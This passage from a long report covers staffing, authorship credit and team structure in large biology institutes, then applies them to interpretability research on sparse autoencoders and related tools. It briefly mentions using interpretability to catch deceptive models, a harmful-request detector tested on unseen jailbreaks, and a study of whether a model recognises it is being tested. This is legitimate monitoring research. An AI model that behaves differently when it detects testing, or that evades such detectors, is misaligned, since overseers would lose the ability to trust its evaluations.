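Arc is also too young for a turnover rate to mean much. It had nearly 200 people in early 2025, according to Arc Institute's *Senior Scientist, Molecular Engineering*, and now has more than 300, so at least a third of its staff must have arrived in less than two years. Only one senior change is easy to see from outside. Arc Institute's *Chief Technology Officer* (2026) advertised for a replacement for Dave Burke, who was becoming an adviser to spend time with his family.

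Fifteen of the 19 employees in one alphabetical stretch of the Allen Institute's March 2025 staff directory were still listed 15 months later, and at least two had moved up a grade. This sample is far too small to give a retention rate, and it includes office staff as well as scientists. People can also disappear from a staff directory without leaving the institute.

Imperial's figures come closest to measuring how long people stay, but they cover university researchers, most of whom are postdocs. In 2022 Imperial had 1,350 researchers with less than five years' service, or 270 per year of service, and 163 with five to seven years, or about 54 per year. If Imperial had hired at a steady pace, most researchers would have left their posts by about the fifth year. Some became lecturers or moved to technical contracts, and the figures leave them out, so fewer people left Imperial than left these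 posts.

Useful turnover figures from an institute would show how many staff left each year by grade, and separate those who resigned from those whose projects closed. They would also count postdocs separately, since their jobs are supposed to end. Otherwise an institute with many postdocs could seem unable to keep its staff when the postdocs had only finished their training.

### What long-serving staff preserve

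One PI at Imperial said that when an experienced researcher leaves, "the knowledge will take years to bring back, if ever". A researcher in the medical faculty said that a PI with many new students and postdocs has no time to go through raw data with each of them, so experienced colleagues do it. Newman and colleagues concluded that long-term researchers keep a lab's methods consistent over time.

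This evidence is testimony from people who chose to answer a survey, and PIs who value such staff were probably more likely to reply. Newman and colleagues did not compare the results of labs with and without long-serving researchers. But 87% of the PIs had extended a researcher's contract and 64% had found temporary money to cover a gap between contracts, which suggests that many found these researchers hard to replace.

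A pipeline needs less of this personal knowledge, because staff write down each step and check the results. The Allen Institute can train a new surgeon to follow the same procedure as the last one, and the data should remain comparable. Experience matters more when the work changes. For example, written instructions for the adult brain were not enough for the atlas of the developing mouse brain. An institute that has only written procedures will struggle to design new experiments.

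### The risks to staff

Someone who spends ten years on one step of a pipeline may become very good at a job that few other employers offer. A specialist in preparing brain tissue for one type of microscope has fewer options than a programmer, whose skills are useful almost anywhere. The specialist may also have few first-author papers, which matter to universities when they hire. Data scientists on the NIH's large neuroscience teams have a similar problem, and *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* says it is difficult to reward work that publications and citations measure poorly.

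Closures are a bigger risk for people with narrow skills. When Janelia phases out its rodent work, staff who specialise in mice will have to learn something else or leave, whatever their standing. An institute can reduce this risk by moving them to other work, as the Allen Institute seems to have done with Michael Buice. He was an associate investigator when he worked on the Observatory's imaging survey, and in June 2026 the directory listed him as a full investigator, although the division that ran the survey had closed. He is only one scientist, and a senior one, so his case may not be typical of technicians.

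Redeploying staff also takes managers who know how to do it. In the CEDARS survey, 94% of managers felt confident about recruiting staff fairly, but only 47% felt confident about guiding someone through redeployment.

A staff scientist's job in a PI's lab depends on that PI's grants and on when the PI retires. An institute has more positions it can move staff into, but it can also end a whole line of work at once.

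### The case for turnover

Long service also has drawbacks for an institute. People who have built a successful programme want to continue it, which is why Janelia once planned to limit each research area to 15 years. New recruits can also bring techniques that nobody at the institute knows, but an institute that isn't growing can't hire them unless someone leaves.

Staff who leave can also help the rest of science. Rubin and O'Shea expected people trained at Janelia to change the places they moved to, which would spread its methods further than its papers could. For example, a biology department that hires a former Janelia microscope builder gets someone who can make the instrument work and teach others to use it.

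In 2019, Janelia's group leaders had fixed terms so that the research questions would change, while staff in the labs, project teams and shared facilities could stay longer and keep the expertise.

Group leaders bear more of the burden of change under this arrangement, but they get transitional money, which makes them attractive to other employers. Rubin and O'Shea described no equivalent for staff. No HHMI job is permanent, though, and a specialist whose project has closed may find it just as hard to move to another employer.

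## Who gets credit for work done by large teams?

A staff scientist whose project ends has to persuade another employer that their work was good. In biology the usual evidence is a list of published papers, and employers look closely at where the person's name appears on each. This custom suits a lab where a student works under a professor, but it works poorly for a pipeline where dozens of people each do one step.

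### How biologists read an author list

The Transmitter's *At the credit crossroads* describes the rule that most neuroscientists use. They assume that the first author did the work, the last author supervised it, and everyone in between helped a little. In a typical lab the first author is a student or postdoc and the last is the PI. (The Transmitter is a neuroscience news site whose parent organisation, the Simons Foundation, also funds the IBL.)

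Crediting only the first and last authors leaves no one out when a paper has two authors, as many early neuroscience papers did. But The Transmitter's *The last two-author neuroscience paper?* reports that the average number of authors per paper in the journal Neuron rose from about 4.6 in 1996 to 8.6 in 2023. One 2023 paper in Nature Neuroscience had 209 authors, so a reader who looks only at the first and last names learns nothing about the other 207.

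Pipeline staff usually appear in the middle of the author list, and some are not listed. The Society for Neuroscience expects every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. Under the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Authorship criteria*, neither providing technical services nor raising money is enough on its own. A technician who performs 200 faultless surgeries by following someone else's procedure might not qualify for authorship.

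Projects differ in whom they list as authors. Hongkui Zeng, who directs the Allen Institute for Brain Science, told The Transmitter that the institute's papers list as authors many of the technicians and managers who contributed, even when a few people led the work. FlyWire, the fruit fly connectome project, was stricter. Its website names all 292 people who made a significant number of corrections or labelled a cell, but its main paper has 46 authors.

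One argument for short author lists is that long ones make it hard to tell whose work you are reading and who is responsible for it. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, holds this view and calls adding names as a courtesy "decor authorship". But a surgeon in a pipeline is responsible for the surgeries, and an ordinary author list of any length can't show which part of the work each person is responsible for.

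### One paper with 100 authors

Suppose an institute publishes a dataset in a paper with 100 authors. The first author planned the study with the last author and wrote the first draft. The last author directs the programme and raised the money. Fifty technicians ran the experiments and 20 engineers wrote the software. Eighteen scientists and managers analysed and checked the data and kept the project on schedule. Ten colleagues only commented on the draft.

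The table divides one paper's worth of credit among them in three ways.

| | First-and-last rule | Equal fractions | Declared roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Last author | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Each of 18 other scientists and managers | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Each of 20 engineers | 0 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Each of 50 technicians | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Each of ten colleagues who commented | 0 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

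If only the first and last authors get credit, 98 of the people on a 100-author paper get none. The technicians among them have no professional incentive to get it published unless their employer rewards them in some other way.

Equal fractions give everyone a small share of the credit. A technician would need 50 papers like this one to match a single paper written with one other person. Each of the ten colleagues who read the draft gets as much as an engineer who spent three years on the software. Equal fractions could also hurt technicians in small labs. Adding a third name to a two-author paper cuts each original author's share from a half to a third, so a PI and a student would have a reason to leave the technician off.

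The last column uses a standard list of 14 roles, described below. Each role is worth one-fourteenth of the paper, split equally among the people who declare it. The first author drafted the paper alone and shared the planning with the director, which makes one and a half roles, or 0.11. All 50 technicians declare "investigation", the role for running experiments, so each gets about 0.0014. That is less than they get under equal fractions, and a fifth of what each colleague gets for commenting on the draft.

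This happens because pipeline work needs many people in the same role. If investigation counted for half the paper instead of a fourteenth, each technician's share would return to 0.01. The result depends on the weights, and there is no obvious way to weigh surgeries against ideas. Declared roles are more useful as a description, for example to an employer who needs someone to run experiments and wants to know which of the 100 did so.

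Some rankings avoid the problem by leaving out papers by large teams. The Transmitter reports that in 2022 the data company Clarivate began excluding papers with more than 30 authors when it identifies "highly cited researchers", so those papers count for nobody, including the person who wrote the text.

### Fourteen standard roles

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, lists 14 roles: conceptualisation, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, drafting, reviewing and editing, visualisation, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. One person can hold several roles, and a project need not use all of them. CRediT came into general use in 2015, became an American national standard in 2022 and has been adopted by hundreds of journals, according to Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) in *Enhancing, Understanding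 and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*.

For pipeline staff, the main benefit of the CRediT taxonomy is that it lists "software", "data curation" and "project administration" alongside "conceptualisation" as recognised kinds of work. It can also help to settle arguments about authorship. In the NIH's own laboratories, researchers who disagree each fill in a spreadsheet showing who did what under the 14 headings, according to *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*. The spreadsheet includes definitions, so both sides mean the same thing by "methodology".

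CRediT has two weaknesses for large teams. First, *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* points out that it describes authors without deciding who should be one, so it doesn't help a technician who was left off the list. Second, its categories are broad. A surgeon and a microscope operator would both declare "investigation", although an employer who needs one would rarely want the other.

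The third weakness is that a list of roles doesn't show how much each person did. One possible solution is to rate each person's responsibility for each role. In *Aligning Roles and Responsibilities*, a study of medical students' research projects, students and their supervisors separately rated the student's responsibility for each role from 0 (none) to 3 (primary). Asking both people also provides a check on exaggeration.

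Some neuroscientists display roles as a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each role. SfN's *Thriving in the Era of Team Science* describes a 2019 workshop where Saskia de Vries of the Allen Institute presented a version that Nick Steinmetz had proposed. A grid doesn't have a first or last place the way a list does, so it draws attention to what people did.

### The International Brain Laboratory's rules

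The IBL, the network of about 20 labs that ran one experiment together, had to work out how to credit technicians, programmers, postdocs and PIs who worked for different employers. Its 2026 paper, *20 Lessons in Team Science*, lists credit among the problems that collaborations of every size face. The IBL decided to publish some papers as a group and allow others that list one young scientist first.

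Under *IBL Publication Policy* (Bayer, Harris and colleagues, version dated February 2021), "platform papers", which present shared tools or important new datasets, list "The International Brain Laboratory" as first author, and individual names may follow. On other papers the group's name can go anywhere in the author list. A student's thesis only has to acknowledge the group.

Any member can join an author list at any stage by sending the current authors a statement of what they contributed. The authors also keep a record of contributions while they work on the draft. A programmer therefore has to ask for credit but doesn't have to wait for a PI to remember their work. Authors usually appear in order of contribution, unless they all agree on another scheme.

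Before a paper goes public, at least two PIs review it for anything that could damage the collaboration. A working group on publications handles disputes, and its members step aside when their own lab is involved. The rules may have changed since 2021, because the International Brain Laboratory's *Policies* now lists a separate policy on authorship and credit.

The IBL borrowed group authorship from CERN. Hannah Bayer, then its executive director, told The Transmitter that it was not everybody's first choice, so the IBL compromised by adding an alphabetical list of contributors after the group's name. Its 2021 paper on mouse behaviour lists contributions in 24 categories over two full pages. A separate grid uses darker shades of purple for larger contributions. Bayer says the IBL has tried several methods and that the result is "pretty messy".

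For "personal projects", the IBL keeps the old author order, with the scientist who drove the research first and the PI last, and lists itself in the middle. It created this category because trainees still need first-author papers to get jobs, so its most ambitious rules apply only to the work its members do together.

Other collaborations have similar rules. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Predictive Processing Community Collaboration Policy* also lets contributors opt in, requires a CRediT-style statement and encourages alphabetical order for teams of more than 20. ManyBabies, an international network of infant research labs, writes down at the start of each project which contributions will earn authorship. Its executive director, Heidi Baumgartner, says on *Thriving in Team Science*, a podcast from the NIH institute NINDS, that some members first saw the agreements as needless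 bureaucracy. She thinks they particularly protect students, who might otherwise learn their place in the author list from the most powerful person on the project just before submission.

### Datasets and software that others can cite

Another remedy is to treat a dataset or program as a publication that other scientists can cite. Its makers give it a permanent identifier, usually a DOI like those used for journal articles, or describe it in a short "data paper". *Research disemmination*, a guide to open research practices, explains that the citations bring the makers academic credit. The Allen Institute missed part of this benefit when it released its first Observatory data without permanent identifiers.

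This suits staff teams because it credits them for what they were hired to make. Staff can also publish their procedures. Bosiljka Tasic, a director at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, says the institute tries to post its standard pipeline procedures on protocols.io, a website for sharing methods. A technician who improved a staining method could then point to a public document that describes it.

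A dataset has an author list too, and someone still has to decide whose names go on it and in what order. Credit is as hard to divide among 100 names on a dataset as among 100 names on a paper. It is much clearer who deserves credit for a program written by two engineers, so citable software probably helps engineers more than citable data helps technicians.

Employers also have to look at these records. *Ten simple rules for recognizing data and software contributions* (Puebla, Ascoli and colleagues, 2024) gives advice on counting them in hiring, promotion and tenure, which suggests that universities do not yet do so routinely.

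### Do hiring committees use any of this?

People who have watched the hiring process mostly say it doesn't give enough credit for work on large teams. Bayer told The Transmitter that interviewers still don't see a postdoc with many dark purple squares as sufficiently independent. Dan Birman, a former IBL postdoc who is now a software engineer at the Allen Institute, told the Simons Foundation that recruiters should look first at what each person did. He suggests that they can currently see a name in the middle of the author list and make assumptions.

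Studies of universities report similar findings. In *Is team science valued in the academic promotions process?*, a case study of one university, many interviewees said that leading a grant and being first or senior author still mattered most. A couple had noticed a shift, and one thought their department now treated collaborative papers much like other papers. *Team science criteria and processes for promotion and tenure* cites an analysis of 92 universities in several countries, which found that they emphasised publications, author order and grants more than contributions to teams. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Engaging the open science framework in quantifying and tracing scientists’ research credits* that recruiters look at who is first and last author and overlook the contribution statement at the end of a paper.

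Much of this evidence is opinion, and the rest comes from interviews and written criteria. None of these works tested how committees respond to information about contributions, for example by giving two committees the same CV but including a grid of contributions for only one of them.

Part of the explanation is that a committee with 200 applicants can count first-author papers in minutes, but would have to open every paper and read its contribution statement to learn what each person did. Publishers store CRediT roles in a form computers can read, but The Transmitter notes that even ORCID, which gives researchers a permanent ID and public profile, doesn't summarise someone's roles across a career. A one-page summary showing that an applicant wrote software for 12 papers and led the analysis in three would be almost as quick to read as an author list.

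### What medical schools reward

The best evidence on formal policy comes from American medical schools. *Promotion and tenure policies for team science at colleges/schools of medicine* (McHale, Ranwala and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2012 survey of 60 institutions in an NIH programme that promotes team research. Administrators at 43 replied. Ten said their promotion policies did not refer to team science, and the other 33 sent extracts from theirs.

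Of those 33 schools, 27 (82%) had criteria for taking part in team science, but only 16 (48%) told candidates how to document what they had done. These are the usual percentages, and they leave out ten schools that replied but had nothing to send. With those schools included, 63% had criteria and 37% gave guidance on documentation. Only two schools included team science in their definition of scholarly excellence.

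McHale and colleagues read the full policies of 57 schools in the same programme, because relying on extracts chosen by administrators is risky. They identified 357 career paths, each a combination of rank, role and tenure eligibility, and scored how much each one valued team science. A score of 1 meant that only independent achievements counted, 3 meant that team science counted equally with them, and 4 meant that team science was the criterion. The average score was 2.41. Although 95% of the schools gave team science some support on at least one path, 54% had at least one path with no guidance on documenting team science.

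Schools valued teamwork most in the lowest-status jobs. It counted more toward promotion to associate professor than to full professor, more in non-tenure-track posts than in tenure-track ones, and more in clinical and teaching roles than in research roles. Five schools had created career paths specifically for team scientists, but paths that emphasised team science were less likely to offer tenure. A researcher could earn a first promotion through teamwork and then lack the independent record needed for the second.

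Medical schools as a whole probably support team science less than these figures indicate, since the programme's members have a particular reason to support it. However, committees may treat team scientists better in practice than their written policies suggest. The problem seems to have lasted, since Lotrecchiano, DiazGranados and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational change readiness for team science*, still found no clearly defined career path for team scientists and named promotion systems that favour individual accomplishments as one of the barriers.

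### Are team scientists still sought after?

Graham Johnson, a team director at the Allen Institute for Cell Science, was more optimistic. He told Tompa that the institute's scientists and engineers are as sought after as they would have been in an academic lab, and that they give as many talks.

Johnson was recruiting for the teams he helps to run. He gave no figures and did not say who was trying to hire his staff. A biotechnology company may want someone with large-scale imaging experience, while a university department may still ask for first-author papers.

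People outside the institute are more worried, especially about trainees. At the 2019 workshops, Chiara Manzini advised young scientists joining a large project to ask how it would highlight their contribution and support their next career move. Roz Segal of Harvard Medical School said that jobs and prizes go to individuals, so credit for a team's work often goes to the senior person or to whoever is best at self-promotion. These are also opinions, but the speakers were not recruiting for a particular team.

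Large teams can help a paper's first author. Sven Dorkenwald was first author of the main FlyWire paper and then won a fellowship with the Allen Institute and the University of Washington. He told The Transmitter that big collaborations let young scientists analyse data they could never have collected themselves. His career doesn't show what happened to the paper's middle authors.

The risk is also smaller for someone with a continuing job than for a postdoc, who has only a few years to build a record that strangers will understand. To test Johnson's claim, the institute could publish where its former staff went, separating those who wanted academic jobs from those who did not.

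### How Janelia counts work for other groups

Janelia can't change how other employers read author lists, but according to Rubin and O'Shea, it explicitly recognises contributions to collaborative work, both ideas and experiments, in its own decisions about hiring, performance reviews, resources and authorship.

If a group leader spends a year building a microscope that a neighbouring lab uses to make a discovery, a university committee would see a name in the middle of an author list. Janelia's reviewers are supposed to count the microscope in the group leader's favour, and the contribution can also affect what resources the group leader's lab gets. Janelia also rewards staff for joining long, risky projects that would not suit a student or postdoc.

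Rubin and O'Shea don't explain how reviewers weigh help given to another lab against a group leader's own discoveries. Anyone can count papers, but often only colleagues know whose advice saved an experiment. Reviews that credit such help therefore depend on what people on the campus say about each other, which is easier to gather in a place with about 40 labs than in a large university. These reviews could also favour people who are well liked.

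One NIH research division, which has no PIs and no tenure, reduces this risk by using outside reviewers. It belongs to the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences, which works on turning discoveries into treatments. *A systems approach to enable effective team science* explains that every four years, reviewers from universities, companies and other government agencies assess each programme as a whole and then each scientist's contribution to it. The division first briefs them on its criteria and how its teams work, since a professor used to judging PIs might otherwise look for first-author papers.

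## Which structure fits large-scale interpretability research?

In biology, staff teams have done best at producing large sets of comparable data, while the methods behind those data often came from small labs. Interpretability research needs both data and methods, so it is easier to choose a structure for each step of a project than for the whole field.

Large language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can record all of them exactly, which neuroscientists can't do with brain cells.

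### The steps of a project

A large project usually starts by running a lot of text through a model and saving the activations. If the model has 4,096 values per token in each layer and each value takes two bytes, the activations for one billion tokens take up about 8.2 terabytes per layer. Forty layers would take up about 330 terabytes.

Real projects can need much more storage. In 2024 Google DeepMind released a large set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that the data for eight billion tokens, at four bytes per value, took up about 110 terabytes for one recording site in one layer. Scaling up the calculation above gives 131 terabytes, which is higher because the model has somewhat fewer than 4,096 values per token. The team recorded three sites in each layer and saved about 22,000 terabytes in total.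 Keeping the data for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating it again.

A single value in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains that the same artificial neuron can respond in unrelated contexts, possibly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries, often called features, from a large dictionary. For example, one feature in a later Gemma model seems to respond to online scams and fraudulent emails.

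An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates a score for every feature and sets any score below a threshold to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by a list of numbers that belongs to that feature, then adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original activation and x̂ is the rebuilt one. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between them. The second is the sparsity term, where λ sets the penalty for each feature the SAE uses. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

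Suppose one SAE has an error of 0.10 with 100 active features, and another has an error of 0.20 with only 20. If λ, the penalty per active feature, is 0.001, their losses are 0.20 and 0.22, so training favours the more accurate one. If λ is 0.002, the losses are 0.30 and 0.24, so training favours the sparser one. Researchers can't work out the right λ from the mathematics alone. Lieberum and colleagues trained versions with several levels of sparsity, which brought their release to more than 2,000 SAEs.

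Researchers then have to label the features, and there can be millions of them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated method for scoring labels. The researchers show a language model some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, and ask it to describe the feature. They then give a model the description with a shuffled list of passages, and ask which ones activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, the label gets a high score.

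A high score doesn't prove that a feature is important to the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that scores of this kind can't distinguish a trained model from one with random weights, which has learned nothing. A labelling pipeline could therefore run smoothly and still produce labels that explain very little.

Features show what a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. To study that, researchers trace circuits, the chains of features that influence one another. They train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates one of the calculations inside a layer instead of copying its activations. Software can then draw a graph of the features that led to one output and remove the unimportant ones, but a person still has to work out what the graph means. McDougall and colleagues traced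 a circuit this way for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete an abbreviation.

Any explanation also needs a test by intervention, in which researchers change a feature and check whether the model behaves as they predicted. The *Interpretability info sheet* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a well-known example. The company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in reply to almost any query. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about, but it doesn't show that the feature captures everything the model represents about the bridge.

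Finally, researchers publish their data and tools so that others can check and extend the work. Every step includes both routine work and work that depends on a scientist's judgement.

| Step | What can follow a standard procedure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Record activations | Running the text, then storing and shuffling the data | Choosing the model, the text and the layers |
| Train an SAE | Running the training with settings that researchers have chosen | Choosing the size and the penalty, and deciding whether an SAE is the right tool |
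| Label features | Collecting examples, then drafting and scoring labels | Deciding whether a label describes something the model uses |
| Trace circuits | Calculating the graph and removing unimportant features | Working out what the graph means |
| Test by intervention | Changing a feature and recording the output | Choosing a test that could prove the explanation wrong |
| Publish tools | Hosting, documentation and help for users | Deciding what other researchers will need |

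### What the engineering involves

In June 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members and wanted at least five more senior engineers and two managers. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) explains that the team's early papers had needed relatively little engineering. The team had since moved from a tiny model to a commercial one, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found tens of millions of features. The company expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in the field.

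Shuffling is a good example of the work. Engineers have to put the activations in random order, or the SAE may learn patterns that come only from the order of the data. This is easy when the data fits on one chip. Anthropic's first method for larger datasets divided the job among many computers, but each had to read all the data, which took hours and later days. By 2023 the team had 100 terabytes to shuffle.

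The engineers then switched to a method that works in passes. Each computer reads its own share of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 files. Together, the first files from all the computers contain the first hundredth of the final order, which can then be shuffled on its own. If one computer can hold 100 gigabytes, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for 1,000 terabytes. After that, the team no longer had to think about shuffling.

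Anthropic says the problem was not novel, so a PhD student who solved it would have had little to put in a thesis. But the research could not have grown much further until someone solved it. Labs that rely on trainees tend to be bad at this kind of work, for the reasons Thompson and Chapin give for academic software in general.

Anthropic did not give the job to a separate department, though. People on the team often switched between research and engineering, and the company called the two inseparable. This account comes from a recruitment post, so it was bound to stress the need for engineers. Even so, it describes a team in which scientists and engineers share one goal, unlike the Allen Institute's pipeline, where each team repeats one step.

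### Tools that others can use

Gemma Scope was a larger production job and took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Earlier studies of modern models had mostly trained SAEs on a single layer, but Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer of two models and part of a third. They wanted other researchers to be able to trace circuits, which may pass through any layer. The hemibrain team had a similar reason for mapping every part of its volume.

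The paper has ten authors, and its contribution statement is much more specific than a list of CRediT roles. Tom Lieberum led the work on fast data loading and ran the evaluations. Senthooran Rajamanoharan designed the type of SAE used and led the training. Lieberum and Vikrant Varma designed the main codebase, which relied on software written largely by János Kramár. Arthur Conmy led the public release, Lewis Smith wrote the tutorial, and Neel Nanda coordinated the launch. The acknowledgements list 29 other people, so the author count understates the labour involved.

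Data loading is a case where one engineer's work helps everyone. Training a single SAE on the nine-billion-parameter model requires reading more than a gigabyte of data per second. The team therefore built servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to several training jobs. Researchers training SAEs separately would each have had to read the same data.

The second release was much bigger, but the paper has only six authors. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110,000 terabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters, for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Callum McDougall did most of the work, on a codebase adapted from the first release. Once a team has good infrastructure, one person can do what would otherwise take a group. This depends on the code staying usable after its writers move to other work, which is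 a strong argument for continuing staff.

Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data created by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, is an even smaller operation. When it announced its focus on SAEs in 2024, Lin was the only person working on it full-time, with a year's funding and help from Joseph Bloom on its direction. Users can now search more than 50 million features and other directions inside models. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, they can test ideas without setting up software or having their own GPU. Lin open-sourced the code in March 2025 and released four terabytes of datasets with it (Lin 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*).

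Academic researchers also need access to large models. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which alone take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Few university labs have enough graphics processors to run it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs such models on shared computers and lets researchers inspect and change their activations remotely. Northeastern University (2024) reported that it would lead the project with $9 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF). According to NSF, no academic platform offered this at the time.

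NDIF is much like a shared facility in biology, because it lets a small lab with an original idea work on a very large model without hiring anyone to host it. NDIF says a team at Northeastern develops it, while a national centre at the University of Illinois provides the computing power. It also employs other professional staff besides programmers. One of them, a biomedical engineer with a PhD, has run its technical workshops and outreach since 2024, according to Khoury College of Computer Sciences' *Emma Bortz*.

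These projects vary widely in size, even when they produce similar tools.

| Project | People | How they divided the work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interpretability team, 2024 | 18 members | Members often moved between research and engineering |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Ten authors | Different people led the data loading, the training and the release |
| Neuronpedia, 2024 | One full-time engineer | A second person helped with direction and product management |
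| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Six authors | One did the bulk of the project, using code that others had written |

Circuit tracing can need larger groups. McDougall and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the biology of a large language model*, which has 27 authors. The tools also need much more compute as models get deeper. Transcoders that connect every layer to every later one need about four times as many parameters when the number of layers doubles. Google DeepMind trained these transcoders for only the two smallest models in Gemma Scope 2.

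### Google DeepMind's change of course

This infrastructure is useful only if the method is worth scaling. In an undated progress update, Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale up SAEs and study the basic science behind them. In March 2025, about seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, the team said it would put less work into that science.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually be useful for ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with something simpler. They chose the task of detecting requests for help in causing harm, and compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each value in an activation.

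The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar requests because a classifier that relied on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data.

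The linear probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used five or more SAE features did nearly as well on familiar data but worse on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Smith and colleagues then adjusted the SAEs on chat data, in case the originals had missed concepts that appear mainly in conversations. The results improved but still didn't match the probe.

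SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team fixed the data, which helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues still think SAEs are useful for finding this kind of problem.

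In the discussion of the post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed with part of the conclusion. He argued that a perfect SAE might still lose to a linear probe on this task, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs divide activations into the right concepts. He also thought that if a simple method solves a task, the task didn't need interpretability.

Marks is right that one task can't settle the matter, but the team had other reasons. Other groups had reported poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Smith and colleagues worried that there were so few clear successes after so much work, and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Marks accepted many of these reasons. He said he had always thought of SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations, while many others had hoped for a complete and accurate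 list of a model's concepts.

### The wrong unit

People mapping a fly's brain can agree on what counts as a neuron, and two teams that mapped different flies found largely the same cell types. Nobody has shown that an SAE's features are units in the same sense. Lieberum and colleagues describe "feature splitting", in which one feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. The 2025 paper on random transformers cites a paper titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Smith and colleagues doubt that current SAEs come close to finding a model's true concepts, and are unsure whether such concepts exist.

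Suppose an institute had hired 60 people in 2024 to train SAEs, label features and check the results. It would probably have set targets for reconstruction error and sparsity, since both are easy to measure. The staff could have met those targets every quarter without learning whether the features were useful, which is the main danger of building a pipeline too early. Smith and colleagues now advise SAE researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and more on finding out what limits the method.

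Quality checks would not have caught the problem, because researchers had not agreed on what a good SAE is. Lieberum and colleagues said in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure, and McDougall and colleagues said the same in 2025. A microscope team at the Allen Institute can reject a blurred film, but an SAE with a low reconstruction error may still be useless for a given task.

Google DeepMind changed course quickly, probably because the people who made the tools also tested them. Seven of the eight people who wrote the 2025 post also wrote the Gemma Scope paper. If separate staff had made the SAEs for investigators in other labs, those staff might have heard about the problems much later. They would also have had jobs to protect and been less likely to publish a negative result about their own product.

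The team's aims have since changed considerably. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move from trying to understand models completely to working on practical tasks that test whether a method works on current models. One of its examples is an Anthropic study of whether a model recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a fixed adjustment to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

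AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further, arguing that the whole attempt to reverse-engineer models rests on a flawed assumption. If so, good organisation could not rescue the field. But Google DeepMind's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because its linear probe also worked by reading the model's activations.

Releasing Gemma Scope may also have been justified. The team used its SAEs in the experiments that exposed their limits, and the release let outsiders test them too. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, although *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the company had made basic research on such tools a lower priority. Outside researchers used Gemma Scope 2 in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, published in May 2026, which suggests that a tool can be worth maintaining after its makers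 have stopped trying to improve the method.

### A new method in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), which uses a different unit and introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the J-lens measures how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words.

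A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to rebuild activations, and researchers work out afterwards what its features do. The J-lens starts from the effect of activations on what the model will write. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts it finds work like a "global workspace", the small part of brain activity that, in one theory, is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to a plan or an image that a person can describe, unlike the unconscious control of posture or breathing.

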